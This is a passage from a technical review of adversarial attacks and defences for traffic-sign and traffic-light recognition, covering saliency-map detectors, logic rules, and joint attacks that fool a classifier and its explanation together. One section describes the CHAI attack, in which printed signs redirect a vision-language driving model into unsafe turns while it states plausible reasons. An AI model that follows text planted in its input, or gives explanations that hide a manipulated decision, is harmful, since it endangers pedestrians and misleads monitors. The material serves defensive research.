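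To detect the triggers, Mahmoud and Isaac made saliency maps of clean and triggered images and trained a second network to tell them apart. They made the maps with Grad-CAM and Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which traces an output back to patterns the network has learned. For comparison, they ran two existing methods that detect unusual activity inside the network.

| Method | Visible: precision | Visible: recall | Invisible: precision | Invisible: recall |
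|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 99.96% | 99.91% | 99.90% | 99.87% |
| CRP | 92.5% | 91.6% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| Activation Subset Scanning | 87.6% | 85.3% | 69.4% | 68.2% |
| Artificial Brain Stimulation | 82.4% | 80.7% | 53.2% | 51.6% |

The result for visible triggers is not very surprising, because a patch that always appears in the same place should produce a bright spot in the same part of the saliency map. Invisible triggers create no obvious region to find, yet Grad-CAM detected them almost as well as visible ones. NoiseCAM, however, performed close to chance on traffic signs attacked with faint noise.

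Training probably explains much of that difference. NoiseCAM applies a fixed rule, while Mahmoud and Isaac trained a separate attack detector for each kind of trigger, using labelled maps of the same kind it later had to find. Their test therefore does not support their description of the method as independent of the trigger. The owner of a tampered network would not normally have examples of the attacker's trigger, and anyone who did could look for it directly. A more informative test would be to train the attack detector on visible patches and then try it on faint noise, or at least on a patch with a different pattern and position.

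## Sign recognisers that decide by readable rules

A saliency map describes a decision that a network has already made. Other recognisers decide by applying rules to features that a person can name, such as an octagonal outline or the word "STOP". The rule that produces the label is also its explanation, so the explanation always matches how the label was chosen. Nearly all the experiments below use traffic signs, and none uses traffic lights.

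### How a program learns a rule

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is machine learning that produces logical rules instead of network weights. The user supplies positive examples, negative examples and background knowledge, which is a list of facts about each example. The program then looks for rules that satisfy

$$B,\,H\models E$$

Here B is the background knowledge, H the set of rules, E the examples, and ⊨ means "logically implies". In practice, the rules should cover as many positive and as few negative examples as possible.

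Suppose the program gets one stop sign as a positive example and one speed-limit sign as a negative example:

| | Colours | Shape | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | red, white | octagon | a word close to "stop" |
| Speed-limit sign | red, white | circle | the number 30 |

Aleph, an older ILP program, starts with the longest rule that fits the stop sign: red, white, octagonal, and with a word close to "stop". It then searches for a shorter rule that still excludes the negative example. Colour can't distinguish the signs because both are red and white, but either the octagon or the word would be enough. If the rule doesn't cover all the positive examples, Aleph repeats the process for the rest.

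Metagol, a newer program, builds rules by filling in templates. One template links x to y through a third thing, z. For a stop sign, x is the sign, z is the word on it and y is "stop". The templates leave fewer rules to search through, which is probably why Metagol needs fewer examples.

### A rule for stop signs

Chaghazardi, Fallah and Tamaddoni-Nezhad (2023), in *Explainable and Trustworthy Traffic Sign Detection for Safe Autonomous Driving*, used both programs to tell stop signs from other signs. Their software turns each image into facts in four steps:

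1. It removes the background and smooths out noise.
2. It selects the pixels within certain colour ranges and ignores small areas.
3. It traces the outline of each coloured area and fits a polygon to it.
4. A text reader called EasyOCR looks for words and numbers. A word counts as close to "stop" if the two have at least three letters in common.

Aleph and Metagol learned the same rule:

```
traffic_sign(A, stop_sign) :-
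    has_word(A, W),
    closely_match(W, stop).
```

In words, sign A is a stop sign if it has a word W on it and W is close to "stop". Metagol found this rule from one stop sign and one other sign, while Aleph needed eight of each. The clean images came from Wikimedia Commons. A companion paper by Chaghazardi, Fallah and Tamaddoni-Nezhad (2023), *A Logic-based Compositional Generalisation Approach for Robust Traffic Sign Detection*, lists ten stop signs, ten 45 speed-limit signs and ten other signs. The first paper covers one class of sign and the companion two, while GTSRB has 43.

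On a clean stop sign, the text reader finds "STOP" and the rule gives the right label. If a sticker hides the T, the reader may output "SOP", which still shares three letters with "stop", so the label stays the same. If a larger sticker hides the S and the T, only "OP" remains and the rule fails, although the sign is still a red octagon. An engineer could see immediately that the text reader caused the error.

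The rule ignores colour and shape because the examples could be separated without them. A board reading "SHOP" or "POST" would also meet the three-letter criterion and count as a stop sign. Requiring an octagon as well would prevent this, but the recogniser could then miss a real stop sign if it misread the outline.

### How strong the 100% result is

Chaghazardi and colleagues tested the rule on images of stop signs altered by two published attacks. RP2 adds visible markings, such as black and white stickers, and was tested in three styles. AdvCam disguises its changes as natural-looking stains. They compared the rule with a convolutional network trained on GTSRB. The companion paper adds a Siamese network, which compares pairs of images and can learn from a few examples. The table shows the share of attacked stop signs that each recogniser identified correctly.

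| Attack | Learned rule | GTSRB network, first paper | GTSRB network, companion paper | Siamese network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, subtle | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RP2, camouflage graffiti | 100% | 0% | 0% | 35.9% |
| RP2, camouflage art | 100% | 6.6% | 0% | 0% |
| AdvCam | 100% | 66.6% | 83.3% | 47.5% |

Neither paper gives the number of attacked images. The GTSRB network's scores are consistent with sets as small as 15 camouflage-art images and six AdvCam images. With six images, the difference between 66.6% and 83.3% would be one image. With 15 images, a recogniser that fails 18% of the time would get a perfect score in about one test in 20.

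Nobody attacked the feature extractor itself. RP2 and AdvCam are designed to fool neural image classifiers while people can still recognise the sign, and a text reader can often read a sign that people can read. But Chaghazardi and colleagues note that EasyOCR also uses neural networks, so an adaptive attacker could target it directly. The test shows that attacks on one kind of recogniser may not work on a very different one, which is useful if a car runs both. It does not support the first paper's claim that the method is "fully robust against adversarial attacks".

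The companion paper's rule for the other class requires the number 45 exactly, so a single misread digit would make it fail. The attacked images included no speed-limit signs.

Ordinary ILP also handles uncertain readings poorly. Hillerström and Burghouts point out in *Towards Probabilistic Inductive Logic Programming with Neurosymbolic Inference and Relaxation* (2025) that many ILP methods cannot learn from probabilistic background knowledge. If a text reader outputs a word with 55% confidence, such a method has to either enter the word as a fact or leave it out.

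### Checking a network's label against known facts

Rules can also check a neural network instead of replacing it. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) combines a main sign classifier with smaller models that recognise shapes and contents. Two types of rule connect them. Preventative rules give necessary conditions, such as "a stop sign is octagonal", and permissive rules give sufficient ones, such as "a sign with the word STOP is a stop sign".

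The rules are not absolute, because the smaller models make mistakes too. Each model has a learned weight w, and the pipeline computes the probability of each answer o, where 1 means "stop sign" and 0 means "something else":

$$P(o)\propto\exp\Big(b_o+w_*[o=s_*]+\sum_i w_i[s_i\Rightarrow o]+\sum_j w_j[o\Rightarrow s_j]\Big)$$

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. The main network's answer is s₊ with weight w₊, written with a star in the formula. The outputs sᵢ belong to permissive rules and sⱼ to preventative ones. The term b is a constant for each answer.

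Suppose the main network has weight 2, the word rule 2.5 and the octagon rule 3, with b set to zero. An attack makes the network misclassify a round speed-limit sign as a stop sign. The answer "stop" matches the network's label and does not break the word rule, so it scores 2 + 2.5 = 4.5. The octagon rule adds nothing because the sign is round. "Something else" satisfies both rules and scores 2.5 + 3 = 5.5. The probability of "stop" is therefore 1/(1 + e), or 27%, and the pipeline rejects the network's label.

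If an attack hides a real stop sign from the main network but the smaller models still find the octagon and the word, "stop" scores 2.5 + 3 = 5.5 and "something else" scores 2 + 3 = 5. The pipeline therefore restores the right label with a probability of 62%. Only the permissive rule can recover a hidden sign, because the octagon rule adds 3 to both answers. Under that rule, a sign can be octagonal without being a stop sign.

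Gürel and colleagues tested the pipeline on 12 classes from GTSRB, with 14,880 training images, 972 validation images and 3,888 test images. For the sticker attacks, they replaced the German stop signs with American ones. The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary network with and without the rules.

| Test | Network alone | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Clean signs | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Stickers on stop signs | 5% | 87.5% |
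| Pixel noise, weakest attack | 67.3% | 85.4% |
| Pixel noise, strongest attack | 3.6% | 26.1% |
| Artificial fog | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| Changed contrast | 57.6% | 72.4% |

The rules caused about 43 extra errors on the 3,888 clean signs, but they also helped in fog and poor contrast, where a saliency check might have raised false alarms. The sticker result is less certain because all the accuracies in that test are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests it used only 40 images. In the same test, a network trained on images with blocked-out patches already scored 90% without the rules, and adding them raised its score to 100%.

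The white-box attacks targeted only the main network, not the shape and content models, so they were not adaptive. The researchers also ran black-box attacks using a substitute model trained to imitate the whole pipeline, which comes closer to an adaptive test.

The weights also depend on an assumed balance between clean and attacked images, which Gürel and colleagues set differently for stickers, noise and weather. They also report gains with an even balance across 46 attacks. But in all these settings they assume that at least a fifth of images are attacked, far more than a car would meet on the road.

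### When one attack changes several features

Gürel and colleagues also prove that adding more models can make the pipeline very accurate. In their simplest case, the main network is always right on clean images and always wrong on attacked ones. With n equally good models for each type of rule, the average accuracy is at least

$$1-\exp\big(-2n(\alpha-\varepsilon)^2\big)$$

Here α is how often a model gives its signal when it should, and ε is how often it gives it when it shouldn't. If α is 0.8 and ε is 0.2, the guarantee is 76% with two models for each type and 97% with five.

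The proof assumes that the models make independent errors. This assumption is doubtful when they all receive the same attacked pixels, and later work on signs gives evidence against it.

In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, Chen and Zhao (2025) study a system in which a neural network recognises attributes such as colour and shape, and a separate probability model uses them to choose a class. They let an attacker target the attributes directly. They prove that the probability model adds no weakness of its own, so the system's robustness depends only on the attribute network.

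Their improved version, RNPC, tolerates some wrong attributes in the same way that an error-correcting code tolerates wrong digits. If any two classes differ in at least d attributes, it can correct

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{d-1}{2}\right\rfloor$$

errors, where the brackets mean rounding down. A no-entry sign might have the attributes red, circle and slash. If an attack changes "red" to "blue" and no other class is as close to the result, RNPC still counts it towards "no entry".

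Chen and Zhao selected GTSRB signs with four attributes, so that any two classes differed in at least three of them. RNPC should therefore have classified a sign correctly even if it got one attribute wrong. It classified 99.49% of clean signs correctly, but its advantage over older attribute-based models shrank as the attacks grew stronger, and it did no better than the version without error correction.

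This was because attacking any one attribute also made the network misread the others. In this set of signs, diamonds are always white, so the network may use the diamond shape to decide that a sign is white. On images of five handwritten digits, where each digit was an attribute, RNPC stayed above 80% accuracy under an attack that reduced the uncorrected version's accuracy to below 40%. Each digit occupies its own part of the image, which probably makes it harder for errors to spread.

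*Attack logics, not outputs* (2026) describes the same problem for stop signs. On real signs, the octagon and the word "STOP" always appear together, so a network trained on them cannot learn to tell them apart. Two checks that seem independent may then be testing the same thing. To avoid this, the paper uses 7,227 artificial images that combine shapes, colours and symbols at random, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign.

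Chen and Zhao also reduced the spread by training the attribute network on images in which a random attribute had been attacked. With this training, both of their versions outperformed the older models at every attack strength tested. A third option is to use a separate module for each feature, as in *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models* (2024), which combines a round shape, a red border and individual digits into "speed limit 120". However, the separate modules would still all receive the same manipulated image.

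### Rules that act only during training

Other researchers use rules to train an ordinary network. Chaghazardi, Fallah and Tamaddoni-Nezhad (2024), in *Trustworthy Vision for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a network to predict a sign's class, shape and colour, and penalised it when the three did not fit a rule learned by ILP. If the network gives "no passing" a probability of 0.8, "circle" 0.7 and "red" 0.9, the better of their two methods takes the lowest value, 0.7, and subtracts it from 1 to get a penalty of 0.3.

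The training set contained 1,650 images from 11 GTSRB classes. The paper's charts show that the rules improved accuracy on stop signs under all five attacks tested. Four colours and five shapes allow only 20 combinations, so rules of this type cannot separate all 43 GTSRB classes. For example, a 60 km/h sign and an 80 km/h sign would satisfy the same shape and colour conditions.

*NeuroShield* (2026) also trains a GTSRB classifier with shape and colour rules. It reports accuracy about 18 percentage points higher under FGSM and 17 points higher under PGD than with retraining on attacked images alone. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) replaces the rules with written descriptions of each sign, produced by a model trained on both images and text. According to the paper, this method was the only one of ten that improved robustness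 in every test, and it needed no attacked images for training.

These methods may well produce better classifiers, but they lose much of the benefit of readable rules, because after training an ordinary network makes the decision and an engineer cannot trace a label back to a rule.

### Why traffic lights are harder

Stop signs are the easiest case for readable rules, because their shape, colour and text all identify them. Many other signs have less redundancy. The 60 and 80 km/h signs differ in one digit, so if the recogniser misreads that digit, the remaining features fit the wrong label equally well. Gürel and colleagues add that experts have to design the rules for each application.

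A plain red light differs from a green one in two features, colour and the position of the lit lamp. In Chen and Zhao's formula, d = 2 gives r = 0, so the software could detect a conflict between the features but could not identify which one was wrong. Detecting the conflict might be enough if the car then slowed down. But a distant light covers few pixels, and colour and position normally change together, so a network could easily confuse the two features, as with the octagon and the word "STOP".

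Some attacks would not create a conflict. With false satellite signals, for example, the car reads a real green light, whose colour and position agree. Rules about the order of colours also have gaps. Apollo's older rule accepts green after red, which is the reading an attacker wants.

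## Attacks that leave the explanation looking normal

Unlike a readable rule, a saliency map is calculated separately from the label, so an attacker may be able to change the label while hardly changing the map. A check on the map would then miss the attack at any threshold. The NoiseCAM maps of attacked signs already looked much like those of clean signs, even though the attacks were not designed to preserve the map.

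### Why the label and the map can come apart

The simplest saliency map shows how steeply the class score changes with each pixel. The label depends on how high the score is, so an attacker can change the label without changing the map by lowering the score and keeping its slopes the same.

An invented recogniser with three pixels shows this exactly. Suppose its score is

$$S = 3x_1 + x_2 - 2x_3 - 1$$

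and it labels an image "stop" if S is positive and "other" if S is negative. The slopes are 3, 1 and −2, so a map that shows only their size is (3, 1, 2) for every image. An image with pixel values 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 scores 0.3 and gets the label "stop". If an attacker moves each pixel by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 0.6 to −0.3. The label changes to "other", but the map is still (3, 1, 2).

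The slopes of a real network vary from image to image. For a small change δ to the image, the score and its slopes change by roughly

$$\Delta S\approx\nabla S\cdot\delta,\qquad \Delta(\nabla S)\approx H\delta$$

where H contains the second derivatives, which measure how much each slope changes with each pixel. The attacker wants the first change to be large and the second small. There are many directions to try. A colour crop of 48 by 48 pixels has 6,912 values to adjust, while a Grad-CAM map of 12 by 12 cells has only 144 values to hold steady. For small changes, keeping all 144 fixed rules out at most 144 of the 6,912 independent directions. This doesn't prove that one of the others changes the label, but it suggests that the map is a weak constraint.

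In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) compared the direction that changes the map fastest with the direction that changes the score fastest. The two are the same in a network with a single non-linear step but differ in deeper networks. Ghorbani and colleagues concluded from measurements on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs that the two directions can be at right angles.

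An attacker who wants both a wrong label and a normal map has to solve a joint problem, which can be written schematically as

$$\min_{x'}\ L_{\text{label}}\big(f(x'),c\big)+\lambda\,L_{\text{map}}\big(g(x'),m\big)\quad\text{with}\quad d(x',x)\le\varepsilon$$

Here x is the original image, x′ is the manipulated one, f is the classifier, and g is the saliency method. The attacker wants the wrong label c and the saliency map m, which is usually the clean image's map. Each L grows as the result moves away from its target, and λ sets the weight given to matching the map. The condition on the right keeps the manipulated image close to the original. This is an ordinary attack on the classifier when λ is zero, and a larger λ makes it an adaptive attack on a car that checks its saliency maps.

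### Changing the map but not the label

Ghorbani and colleagues began with the reverse problem, changing the saliency map while keeping the label. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that the network had labelled correctly and three gradient-based saliency methods, not including Grad-CAM. In one example, the network still labelled the image "trailer truck", but the bright area of the map had moved from the truck to a cloud above it.

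This might help an attacker who wants to trigger alarms on correctly read signs so that the car slows down for no reason, but it doesn't help one who wants the car to misread a stop sign.

The experiments also suggest that ordinary noise could cause false alarms. When random noise shifted every pixel value by 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels remained in the top 1,000. The overall shape of the maps changed little, so a check on the rough shape should cope with noise better than one on individual pixels. The small CIFAR-10 photographs were also harder to manipulate than the larger ImageNet ones, which gives some reason to expect the same of small sign crops.

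### Fooling the classifier and the map together

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, attacked the label and the map at once. They assumed white-box access to both the classifier and the saliency method, and chose a random wrong label for each image. For each of two classifiers, they used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that it had labelled correctly. They tested four saliency methods:

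- GRAD takes the slope of the score at each pixel.
- CAM is the forerunner of Grad-CAM and works in a similar way.
- RTS uses a second network that has learned to predict the map directly.
- MASK searches for a small region whose removal sharply lowers the score.

The joint attack produced the chosen label in 96% to 100% of cases, about as often as an attack on the classifier alone did. The network's average confidence in the wrong label was at least 0.98.

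Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the attacked and clean maps by dividing the salient area they shared by the total area that either covered. For MASK, the overlap was 0.21 after an ordinary attack and 0.65 after a joint one. For RTS, it was 0.29 and 0.93. The joint attack also worked on a competition-winning classifier of skin-cancer images, with an average overlap above 0.62 for every explanation method.

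The attacker could even choose a map that had nothing to do with the object. In a further test, the target map was a patch of random shape and position, and the attack still produced the wrong label in at least 99% of cases. The CAM maps differed from the target by an average of 0.04 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and from the clean map by 0.50. Zhang and colleagues suggest that each explanation method captures only one aspect of how the network works, so the attacker has to keep only that aspect looking normal.

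They also prove a limit on the attacker for integrated gradients, a method that adds up the slopes along a path from a reference image to the real one. If the clean image x is the reference, the contributions Δmᵢ of all the pixels must add up to the change in the score. Their absolute values therefore add up to at least as much:

$$\sum_i|\Delta m_i|\ \ge\ f(x')-f(x)$$

So an attack can't raise the score for the wrong label without changing this map, but the change may be hard to see. If the score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 on a sign of 32 by 32 pixels, the map must change by at least 0.8 in total. That is less than 0.001 per pixel if the change is spread evenly. The car also has no clean image to use as a reference. Zhang and colleagues warn that the limit may be too loose to stop an attack.

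These experiments show that a model can misread an image without the error showing in the saliency map. They are weaker evidence about attacks on real roads, because the attacker could edit every pixel of a stored photograph. None of the images came from a test on traffic signs or lights.

### The AmI defence

*Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018) proposed AmI, a defence for face recognition. AmI identifies neurons that respond to features people can name, such as eyes, noses and mouths. It then creates a second version of the network that strengthens these neurons and weakens the others. If the two versions give different labels, AmI raises an alarm, because the original label presumably did not depend on recognisable parts of the face.

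*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) shows that AmI is not robust. Carlini chose a wrong label at random and, ignoring AmI, computed an image that made the original network give that label with high confidence. He then checked whether AmI's second version of the network happened to make the same mistake, and tried again if it didn't. He succeeded with every image, after a median of 25 attempts. AmI therefore detected 0% of the final images, although its false-alarm rate was 9.9%.

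The calculation did not account for the defence, so this was not an adaptive attack, and Carlini expects an adaptive one to be much more efficient. But the 0% applies only to images he had already selected because they got past AmI. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 would mean that AmI let through only about 3% of attempts. That would hinder an attacker who had to make every attempt in front of the target car, but much less so one who could buy the same model and test images at home.

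In *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) criticise Carlini for evaluating AmI only on attacks it had missed. They repeated his attack but changed the setting that controls how strongly AmI amplifies the chosen neurons. AmI then detected all the images that had escaped it. Ma and Ye (2025) published a fuller test in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, which shows how the new setting affects other images.

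| Image after the attack | Default setting | Changed setting |
|---|---|---|
| Right label, not flagged | 4,241 | 437 |
| Right label, flagged | 10 | 4,948 |
| Wrong label, flagged | 10 | 1,320 |
| Wrong label, not flagged | 3 | 0 |

With the changed setting, AmI caught every misreading, but it also flagged 92% of the images the network had labelled correctly. Those images were failed attacks rather than untouched photographs, so 92% is not strictly a false-alarm rate, but it suggests that AmI caught the missed attacks by flagging almost everything. The columns also cover different numbers of images, because Ma and Ye count only 4,264 of their 6,705 attacks as having run successfully at the default setting.

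The re-test was not adaptive either. It applied the new setting to images that Carlini's method had selected to evade the old one, whereas a real attacker would have selected new images. Ma and Ye also had to use a different setting for almost every type of attack to reproduce the detection rates published by Tao and colleagues. With the default setting, AmI detected 19% of one kind of patch attack, compared with the published 97%. In a car, the setting could not be matched to the attack this way, because the type of attack would not be known in advance. The results also varied with the operating system and the software library.

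### Worn signs

An attack on traffic signs may leave the saliency map looking normal even if it wasn't designed to. Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, trained an image generator on 4,529 pictures of damaged and undamaged signs to add realistic cracks, fading, rust and dirt. They then searched for damage that made a sign classifier give any wrong label. Their attacker could see the classifier's confidence values but not its weights.

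The attack's average success rate across eight classifiers was 91% on a mixed set of signs and 93% on a selection of high-quality GTSRB images. The damage also looked fairly natural. Thirty-two people rated the attacked signs 3.66 out of 5 for realism on average, compared with 4.17 for real signs and 2.17 for signs with a simulated laser beam across them.

Irshad and colleagues used Grad-CAM to compare the attacks on a sign containing the digit 8. On the clean sign, the bright area of the map was on the digit. Simulated wear left the bright area on the meaningful part of the sign, although the predicted label was wrong. A laser beam moved it to irrelevant parts of the image. A simulated shadow mostly left it in place but added misleading spots along the shadow's edge. Reflected light moved it to the edges of the reflection.

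These example images don't show how often the map would stay on the digit across hundreds of worn signs, and the attack did not include the map in its objective. Still, they show a gap in the defence's premise, because a network can look at the right symbol and still misread it. The network may read an 8 with the paint missing on one side as a 3 or a 6, and the evidence for the wrong digit is then in the same place as the evidence for the right one.

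A real worn sign could produce the same kind of map. A classifier trained without damaged examples misclassified 9.9% of real damaged signs, and training with the simulated damage reduced this to 4.6%. That improvement is useful even if nobody attacks the car. Retraining protected only partly against the attack itself, raising one classifier's accuracy on attacked signs in the mixed set from 4.6% to 50.7%.

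### Using the map to choose where to attack

An attacker can also use a saliency map to choose where to put a sticker. *An Adversarial Attack on Salient Regions of Traffic Sign* (2023) used class activation maps to find the regions that matter most for the label the attacker wants. In simulation, the attack made a network classify a 60 km/h sign as 80 km/h in 94.6% of cases. In the physical test, the network misclassified the sign in every case and gave the chosen label in 75% of them. The abstract doesn't give the number of physical trials, so these two rates are less certain than the simulated one.

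A network can tell these two signs apart only by the first digit, so its saliency map should be bright there whether it reads the sign correctly or not. The location of the bright spot is therefore little evidence of tampering. SentiNet's pasting test checks the region's contents, but digits from a clean sign might also change the label of other speed-limit signs when pasted onto them, causing false alarms.

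Attackers can also place patches along the sign's outline, another place where a normal saliency map may be bright. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of up to 90% for patches that follow a sign's edge and match its colours and texture. The researchers aimed to hide the patches from people, so the result does not show whether a saliency check would find them.

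The evidence for traffic lights is similar but weaker. The construction-site patch suppressed recognition of the red light without producing a salient region, but Pavlitska and colleagues had not trained it to hide from Grad-CAM.

### When the explanation is a sentence

Some experimental driving systems use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in words. These models can give a reason for their decisions, which seems easier to check than a heat map. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) showed in *CHAI* that printed text can change the decision, and the stated reason can then support the wrong action.

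Burbano and colleagues consider an attacker who holds up or mounts a sign with an instruction on it. The attacker does not know the model's weights, but knows its task and standing instructions and can test signs on it beforehand. The researchers optimised the wording and appearance of the text over several images of a scene so that the sign would also work on images they had not used. An arbitrary instruction often fails. In one scene with pedestrians crossing, the driving model DriveLM correctly stopped despite a sign reading "Proceed", but drove on when the same word appeared in different colours.

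The optimised signs redirected DriveLM in 81.8% of tests. In separate tests with a small robotic vehicle and printed signs, the success rate reached at least 87%. At least some of the DriveLM tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so newer models may respond differently.

The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports that DriveLM braked in one scene to avoid possible collisions, but selected a left turn when the attacker's text was in view, although pedestrians were crossing. Its explanation was that the turn followed the traffic signals or lane markings. In a test with a robotic vehicle, the model's answer mentioned an obstacle and the risk of a collision, but its conclusion was that it was safe to continue.

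A monitor that checked only whether the stated reason was plausible would probably accept the left turn, because obeying signals and lane markings is a good reason to turn. The answer about the obstacle would be easier to catch because it contradicts itself. In both cases, the same model produced the decision and the explanation from the same manipulated image, so the explanation is not independent evidence for the decision. The attackers also needed no separate step to make the two match.

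In CHAI, unlike the other sign attacks, the model reads the text correctly but wrongly treats it as an instruction. A saliency map might well highlight the planted sign, but that would not be suspicious in itself, because a driving system has to pay attention to real road signs too. According to The Decoder, the researchers propose filtering text in images, checking where instructions come from, and training models not to treat arbitrary text as a command, none of which involves checking the explanation.

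### Using several explanation methods

Zhang and colleagues suggest running several explanation methods at once, because an attack on one often leaves traces in another. The table gives the average per-pixel difference (0 means identical) between attacked and clean maps in their tests.

| Attack designed to fool | CAM map | MASK map | RTS map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
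| Classifier and CAM | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Classifier and MASK | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| Classifier and RTS | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

An attack on MASK made the other two maps look even less normal than an ordinary attack did, which supports the proposal. But an attack on CAM also reduced the disturbance in the MASK map by about a third and in the RTS map by about 40%. Converting these differences into detection rates would require knowing how much the maps of clean images vary.

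No adaptive test in the study supports this defence. The attacker could add a term for each method to the joint objective, which Zhang and colleagues name as an open problem. Their test of feature squeezing, which compares an image's label before and after simplifying the image, suggests caution. One version detected about 99% of the joint attacks on RTS, but only 3.4% once the attack's objective included the check, and the RTS maps still closely matched the clean ones.

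Using more methods can also cause more false alarms. If three independent checks each flag 5% of clean images and any one of them can raise the alarm, about 14% of clean images trigger it. If all three have to agree, false alarms become rare, but the attacker needs to fool only one check. The car also has to compute every map in time to brake.

### Training the explanation method

Zhang and colleagues also retrained RTS on joint attacks to produce different maps for clean and attacked images. In their tests, the joint attack no longer produced normal-looking maps, while the maps of clean images hardly changed. This appears to be an adaptive test, since the attack targets the saliency method. The test covers only one saliency method on ordinary photographs, and they report example maps and distances but no detection rate.

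*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) trained a classifier on handwritten digits from MNIST so that its saliency maps were harder to disturb, with little effect on accuracy. This helps against an attacker who changes the map but not the label, and it might reduce false alarms from noise. But if the map stays the same when the image changes slightly, a misreading could also be easier to hide. An attack detector needs a map that stays stable under harmless changes but changes under harmful ones, which is harder to train for than stability alone.

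### Secret and random checks

A manufacturer could keep its explanation method secret. The table gives some support for this, because a car that used RTS would detect an attack prepared for MASK. But secrecy is as weak a protection here as it is for the recogniser, since every car of the same model would probably use the same method. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the explanation usually comes from the classifier, so an attacker who builds a substitute classifier could build a substitute explanation method from it. They left that attack for later work.

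If the defence chose its explanation method or settings at random for each frame, an attacker would find them harder to learn in advance. The attacker could respond by designing an image that works on average over many random choices. Attackers already do something similar with printed patches, using expectation over transformation, which Ji and colleagues describe as a way to cope with changes in light, position and angle. Neither the joint attacks of Zhang and colleagues nor the AmI tests included a random check, so they don't show whether this defence would withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

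### Making the attack more expensive

A defence that attackers can evade may still be worthwhile if evading it makes their attack less effective. When Zhang and colleagues let the attacker edit every pixel, adding the explanation map to the attack's objective barely lowered its success rate. The drop is larger when the attacker can change only a patch. In the adaptive tests of SentiNet and SpaNN, patches that were harder to detect were also less effective.

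These two results are the best evidence from adaptive attacks in favour of checking regions for patches, though neither test used patches on traffic signs or lights. The results also don't apply to simulated wear. In the example that Irshad and colleagues show, the map stayed on the sign's symbol without the attacker making any extra effort to keep it there.

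## Tests on video, in driving simulators and on real roads

Nearly all the saliency checks described so far analyse single images. Tests on video and in moving cars can also show whether an error lasts long enough to change how the car drives, and whether an alarm comes early enough for the car to respond safely.

### Why timing matters

Suppose a car travels at speed v, brakes at rate a and needs time t to check a reading. To stop at the line, it has to begin the check at a distance of at least

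$$D = vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 50 km/h, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 14 metres. A check that lasts a quarter of a second adds 3.5 metres. The car would have to begin SentiNet's 2.5-second check 49 metres away, where a traffic light covers few pixels.

Tests on video also show whether false alarms persist from frame to frame, which tests on shuffled single images cannot. If a check wrongly flags 5% of attack-free frames at 30 frames a second, and these errors are independent, requiring an alarm in three consecutive frames cuts the false alarms to about one every four and a half minutes. But if the errors come from a dirty sign that the check flags in every frame, this requirement removes none of them.

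### Two cameras and a vote

Joshi and colleagues built a benchmark of 500 one-second clips, each showing at least one traffic sign or light. The clips run at 30 frames a second and include a mid-range and a long-range view. The team recorded 165 clips in Texas and took the rest from three public datasets. One dataset, which supplied 45 clips, has only a single camera, so they cropped both views from the same image.

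The researchers then disturbed the clips in five ways: weather, difficult lighting, dirt or objects covering the sign, camera faults such as motion blur, and cluttered scenes. Dirt, graffiti and vegetation caused errors on 31.2% of the signs and lights, almost as many as synthetic patches (34.7%). Any alarm that responds to anything that makes a network misread a sign would therefore also go off for dirt.

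Their defence uses no saliency maps or other explanations. It has three layers:

1. The software reduces each colour channel from 256 levels to 32 and smooths the image with a small median filter, which removes faint pixel noise.
2. It divides the network's class scores by 3 before converting them to probabilities, which makes the network less confident.
3. For each frame, it keeps the readings from the more confident camera, and then takes a weighted vote over five to seven frames.

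The second layer cannot correct a label by itself. If "green" scores 4 and "red" scores 1, dividing the scores lowers the probability of green from 95% to 73%, but green is still the most likely label. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless report that this layer alone cut the attack success rate from 37.4% to 30.8%. They also found that it shrank the gradients an attacker uses by about 40%. This should make little difference to FGSM, which uses only the sign of each gradient, and an attacker who knows about the division can leave it out when computing the attack.

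The choice of camera has a more serious weakness. The software measures confidence by entropy, which is low when one label has nearly all the probability:

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

Suppose a patch makes the long-range camera read green with a probability of 0.95, while the mid-range camera correctly reads red with a probability of 0.80. The software keeps the green reading because its entropy is lower (0.20 against 0.50). It also discards the disagreement between the cameras, which was the best sign that something was wrong. The paper calls this layer "anomaly detection", although the published procedure never raises an alarm.

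Each frame's vote counts in proportion to its contrast, its sharpness and the network's confidence. If two sharp frames with weights of 0.9 and 0.8 show red, and three blurred frames with weights of 0.5 each show green, red wins by 1.7 to 1.5. The weighting helps against brief blur or glare, but not against the steady error caused by a printed patch.

### What the fall from 37.4% to 18.2% measures

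On 100 test clips, the full defence cut the attack success rate from 37.4% to 18.2%. Joshi and colleagues define this rate as the share of all signs and lights in the disturbed images that the network misses, places badly or mislabels, whether or not an attacker caused the disturbance.

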